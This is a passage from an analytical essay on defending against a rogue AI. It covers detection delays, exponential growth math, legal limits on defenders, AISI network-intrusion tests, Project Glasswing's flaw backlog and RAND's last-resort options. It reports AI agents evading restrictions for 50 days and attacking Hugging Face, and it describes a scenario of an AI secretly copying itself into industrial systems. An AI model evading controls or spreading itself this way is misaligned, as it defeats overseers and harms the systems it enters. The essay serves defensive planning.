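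The majority has advantages over a rogue AI that it lacked against guerrillas. Guerrillas can live on food from villages, but the most capable AI needs specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, and people control nearly all of both. These advantages may not last, since smaller models already run on ordinary computers. Even when people own the machines, removing a rogue AI from them could be slow, as removing the Conficker worm was.

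Unlike villages, computers can also record what happens on them. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from such records. But someone has to keep the records and read them, and there are more and more to read. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that security alerts related to AI rose 685 percent between February and June 2026, and that 94.1 percent of them were noise. A team that could barely keep up with these alerts in February could have read only about one in eight by June.

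Finally, defenders can copy their own AIs. If both sides grow at the same rate, a 99-to-1 majority keeps that ratio, which is the core of the strategy-stealing argument. However, copies may share a flaw and fail together, and more copies do not help a majority that has not noticed it is in a contest.

The lesson that a small actor can win by outlasting its opponent's patience carries over least well, because humanity cannot withdraw from a war with a rogue AI. A small actor's ability to hide carries over much better, because a program among millions of others is at least as hard to pick out as a guerrilla in a crowd.

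### Why delay matters more against a growing opponent

The Taliban needed 20 years to win, so it hardly mattered whether their enemies took an extra month to respond. Delay is much more dangerous if the rogue can grow quickly. Suppose a rogue starts with 1 percent of all resources and doubles in size, relative to the majority, every d days. After t days its share is

2^(t/d) / (2^(t/d) + 99).

It reaches parity after about 6.6 doublings, because 2^6.6 is roughly 99. That takes more than six months if it doubles every month, and 46 days if it doubles every week. OpenAI's agents evaded restrictions for longer than that, 50 days, before on-call staff investigated an alert. The table applies the formula to that 50-day lag and to three figures for human intruders from Mandiant's 2025 cases.

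| Delay | Where the figure comes from | Share if the rogue doubles monthly | Share if it doubles weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Median intrusion | 1.4% | 3.9% |
| 50 days | OpenAI's agents, before the investigation | 3% | 59% |
| 122 days | Median espionage case | 14% | 99.9% |
| 393 days | Average Brickstorm case | 99% | Nearly 100% |

Extra resources help the majority surprisingly little against a rogue that keeps doubling. If the majority doubled everything it owned before the contest began, the rogue would need only one more doubling to catch up. If the rogue doubles weekly, finding it a week earlier would help as much as doubling the world's computers.

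These figures depend on the strong assumptions that the rogue grows at a constant rate, the majority does nothing until the delay is over, and nobody notices the growth. The last assumption becomes absurd well before the end of the table, since an AI using half of the world's computers would be impossible to miss. The starting share also favors the rogue. A rogue that began with a millionth of the world's resources would need about 20 doublings to reach parity, or 140 days at one doubling a week, and after 50 days it would have less than 0.02 percent.

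Growth may also stop early. Conficker's probes of one research network rose almost fortyfold in its first night, which is more than five doublings, but the worm could spread only to Windows computers with certain weaknesses. If a rogue AI could break into only 10 percent of the world's computers, its share would level off there, however fast it had grown. An AI also needs far more memory and processing power than a worm, so most of the computers Conficker infected would have been useless to it. Nobody has measured how fast a rogue AI could grow, and weekly doubling is an illustration rather than a forecast.

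### Legal limits on defensive AI

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the law would handicap the defenders. An aligned AI acts for its owners, who are liable for what it does, so it could not break into a stranger's computer to stop a rogue there. The essay considers who might run a defensive AI. A security company has few powers outside its clients' servers. The police can act only in their own territory and only once someone has broken a law, so they might be powerless against an AI that took over by legal means, such as persuasion. An army or a secret service could act abroad but might start a war.

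A rogue AI is much harder to stop if its owner does not believe that it is dangerous, or wants it to take over. OpenAI owned its agents and wanted to stop them, so it needed nobody's permission.

The historical cases support a weaker version of this argument, in which the law slows defenders but rarely stops them altogether. The volunteers who fought Conficker could not legally delete the worm from other people's computers, but the FBI later got a court order to remove the Qakbot malware. Legislators could make such orders faster to get. The essay warns that looser rules would bring their own dangers. A government AI with permission to enter any computer, for example, would be dangerous if the government lost control of it.

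Even where the law allows it, defenders have reasons to hold back. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes a blog post in which Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains these reasons. An attacking AI gets a clear signal of success when a break-in works, but a defending AI often cannot tell whether it has succeeded. The defending AI also works on live systems, where a bad fix can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, which slows defenders down.

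### One undefended domain

According to the essay's "single domain theorem", losing one domain sufficient for takeover means losing everything, so defenders should strengthen their weakest domain first, even if they are less comfortable working there. Suppose the majority has a 99 percent chance of holding each of four such domains but only a 50 percent chance of holding a fifth. If the rogue attacks all five and the outcomes are independent, the majority holds them all 48 percent of the time. Improving the four strong domains to 99.9 percent raises that only to 50 percent, while improving the weak one to 75 percent raises it to 72 percent.

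The theorem applies only if success in a single domain is sufficient for takeover, and whether any domain meets that condition is an open question. An AI that killed most people or took over every computer would still depend on human workers, at least for now. If takeover required success in three domains, with an independent 50 percent chance in each, the rogue would win only one time in eight, compared with seven in eight if any one domain were enough. Success in one domain is clearly enough to cause damage, though.

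The essay ends with an invented example in which a logistics AI secretly copies itself into industrial systems. Two monitoring systems detect this, a crisis center combines their alerts, and operators isolate the AI in time. The example describes well what should happen, but it assumes a center that receives both alerts and can act on them immediately. The CIA and FBI lacked such a center in 2001, as did the Japanese police in 1995.

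### What happens when both sides invest more

AI will probably make both attack and defense easier, so it matters which side gains more when both increase their efforts. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and computer attacks, and finds that in these models, growth in both sides' investment favors the attacker at first and the defender later. A country with few soldiers cannot guard its whole border, so as both armies start to grow, the invader can exploit the gaps until the defender has enough troops to close them.

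A simplified version of the software case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker is left with the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which on average number

100 × p × (1 − p).

If each side independently finds 10 percent of 100 flaws, the attacker has an average of 9 that the defender missed. That number rises to 25 when each side finds half, then falls to 9 at 90 percent and about one at 99 percent. But an attacker may need only one. When both sides find 99 percent of the flaws, there is still a 63 percent chance that the attacker has at least one the defender missed. At 99.9 percent, the chance falls to about 10 percent.

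The reassuring half of this result depends on the defender fixing the flaws it finds. If it fixes only a fraction f of them in time, the attacker has 100 × p × (1 − fp) flaws left to use. When f is less than one half, giving both sides better search tools always raises this number, which helps the attacker. The theory may also not apply to every domain. Nobody can permanently remove a flaw from the human immune system the way a programmer can from software, so biology may never reach a stage at which more investment favors defense.

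### The test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The best recent evidence on attack comes from AISI, which builds simulated company networks to test AI hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one, a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate way in. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberate way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

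*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, $1 million would pay for almost 6,000 attempts. This weakens Rebecca Slayton's argument that computer attacks are expensive because they need so much skilled labor. The models also went beyond known tricks by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools.

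*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists important limits of the test. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and one of Windows' standard protections was off. A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems that they should not have been able to reach at the start. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection but no person or AI watching for intruders and responding to them.

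AISI's result therefore provides little evidence about whether the models could avoid detection, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The result does suggest how quickly a defender would have to respond. Hugging Face took about 58 hours to cut off its intruders, almost four times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A team that reacted within an hour would have had many chances to interrupt the attack.

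In other tests, models still fail against some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "elite". AISI regards its own result as a minimum, because better tools or a larger budget might have helped the models do more.

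### Project Glasswing and the shortage of fixes

Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

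Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and often maintained by volunteers. The model reported 6,202 flaws it rated serious. Reviewers checked 1,752 of these and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had rated them. But by late May Anthropic had told maintainers about only 530 serious flaws, of which they had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

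Those were early results, and Anthropic expected many more fixes to follow. By November, the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws of all kinds in Anthropic's public list, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 flaws to the list but only 15 fixes.

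These numbers make Glasswing look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the public list covers only the open-source work, so it leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. The list also includes flaws that nobody has yet reported to a maintainer, so maintainers can't be expected to have fixed them. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it is not a neutral judge of a rival source. But the security expert Bruce Schneier was also skeptical, and his *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the shortage of fixes weird and criticized Anthropic for refusing to release details.

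Mancur Olson's theory helps explain why Mozilla did so much better than the volunteers. A company that fixes its own product gets much of the benefit, while a volunteer does the work for millions of strangers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, businesses used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws, even though it ran on a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Checking reports also takes a lot of work. In a trial described in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026), GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If funders want more fixes, paying people to write and check them would probably help more than another tool for finding flaws.

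Defenders have limited time to use their head start. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at hacking, and that the gap had narrowed in its later tests. However, it warned that open-weight models might not match the latest jumps as quickly. Publishing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw it repairs. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, leaving users less time to install the fix.

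AI's overall effect on real attacks is still unclear. In early November the head of the NCSC said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that officials had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the agency reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, though none of the weaknesses involved were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). So far, AI seems to have helped ordinary attackers mainly by making familiar methods faster and cheaper, and ordinary precautions should still work against those.

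### Noticing a rogue in time

Different defenses help a majority to notice an attack, to act together and to survive the first blow.

The historical cases support better detection most clearly, because in most of them somebody had the crucial evidence but did not pass it on or act on it. In October 2026, the American agencies CISA, the National Security Agency and the standards body NIST published guidance on rogue AI agents. The guidance lists ten practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

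Reporting may be the most valuable of these, since OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the attacker as soon as they compared evidence. But companies have the least incentive to do it well, because a company that reports its own rogue agents takes the blame while other companies get most of the benefit. The guidance is voluntary, so it does not change that incentive. A law that required prompt reports and protected companies that reported honestly would do more to change it.

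Defenders also need AI tools that will help them. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, argues that safeguards like those that hindered Hugging Face are a general problem for teams responding to attacks. Programs that give trusted defenders fewer restrictions are a sensible answer if developers check who joins, since a rogue AI or a criminal would have good reason to apply.

### Authority agreed in advance

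The people who already had evidence about Aum and OpenAI's agents had no clear instruction to act on it, so earlier detection would not have helped much. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity after an alert unless they can quickly show that the alert is false.

If about 6 percent of alerts are real, as in The Hacker News' figures, a rule of pausing after every alert is worthwhile when a missed attack does more than about 16 times as much harm as a needless pause. That is almost certainly true of a research test but may not be true of a hospital or a power grid. Martin reports that the NCSC suggests judging automatic defenses by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. By those standards, defenders could safely let a machine revoke a password or disconnect one server, but a person should decide whether to disconnect a city.

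Governments would face a harder version of this problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players urgently needed to know who or what was responsible, because the answer would shape how other countries reacted. If officials mistook a rogue AI's attack for a Chinese or Russian one, they might attack the country whose help they needed most. China and the United States could reduce this danger by agreeing beforehand on whom to call and what evidence to share.

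Advance authority also has risks. An attacker that knows the rules can set off a false alarm to get the defenders to disrupt themselves, much as al-Qaeda provoked the United States into spending far more than the attacks had cost. Allowing only brief, reversible actions limits the damage.

### Surviving the first blow

Some attacks will get past every warning system, so the majority also needs defenses that work even when no warning comes, as strong cockpit doors do. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that after the Zero Energy test, the NCSC advised organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

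Such advice makes break-ins rarer, but surviving a successful one takes different preparations. A power company that can run its equipment by hand can keep supplying electricity after losing its computers. An attacker cannot remotely erase backups that are not connected to any network. Physical switches that cut the electricity to a data center would work even if an AI controlled all of the software inside. These measures would also help after a storm or an ordinary criminal attack, so a government can justify them without settling how likely a rogue AI is.

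Records of where the most advanced chips are would also help limit how much a rogue AI could grow. If the most dangerous systems need large numbers of specialized chips, officials with good records would know which buildings to check. The records would not stop a smaller model from running on ordinary machines.

Biology probably deserves the most attention, because a first attack there is the most likely to do irreversible harm. Deaths in a pandemic can't be undone the way a company can restore its computers from a backup. Stocks of protective masks, better air filters and factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine would reduce deaths even if nobody had identified the attacker.

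### RAND's options of last resort

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, the choices would be much worse. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at RAND, examined three technical options that the United States could in theory use alone, at short notice and with global reach.

One defense is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that damages electronics over a huge area, including those that hospitals, water systems and food suppliers depend on. The majority would therefore inflict on itself much of the harm it feared from the rogue. Another country might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate.

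Shutting down the internet would be less violent but probably impossible to do completely. According to iTiger's *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?*, a summary of the study, officials would have to disconnect more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables. They could instead disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, but computers that already had the addresses could still communicate. Even a successful shutdown would leave the AI running wherever it already was. It would also cut the defenders off from one another, as Hamas did to Israel's commanders on October 7.

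Vermeer's remaining option is to send specialized AI after the rogue. One version would copy itself across the world's computers and use up the processing power the rogue needs. The other would hunt the rogue down and destroy it. A more capable rogue might outwit either one, and a program that can spread everywhere and act without permission is itself hard to control and could become a second rogue. It would also need extensive testing in advance, and the tests of 2026 showed how easily agents can escape from tests.

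Vermeer deliberately left out more local measures, which are far less disruptive while a rogue AI is still in one place. For example, OpenAI stopped using the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.
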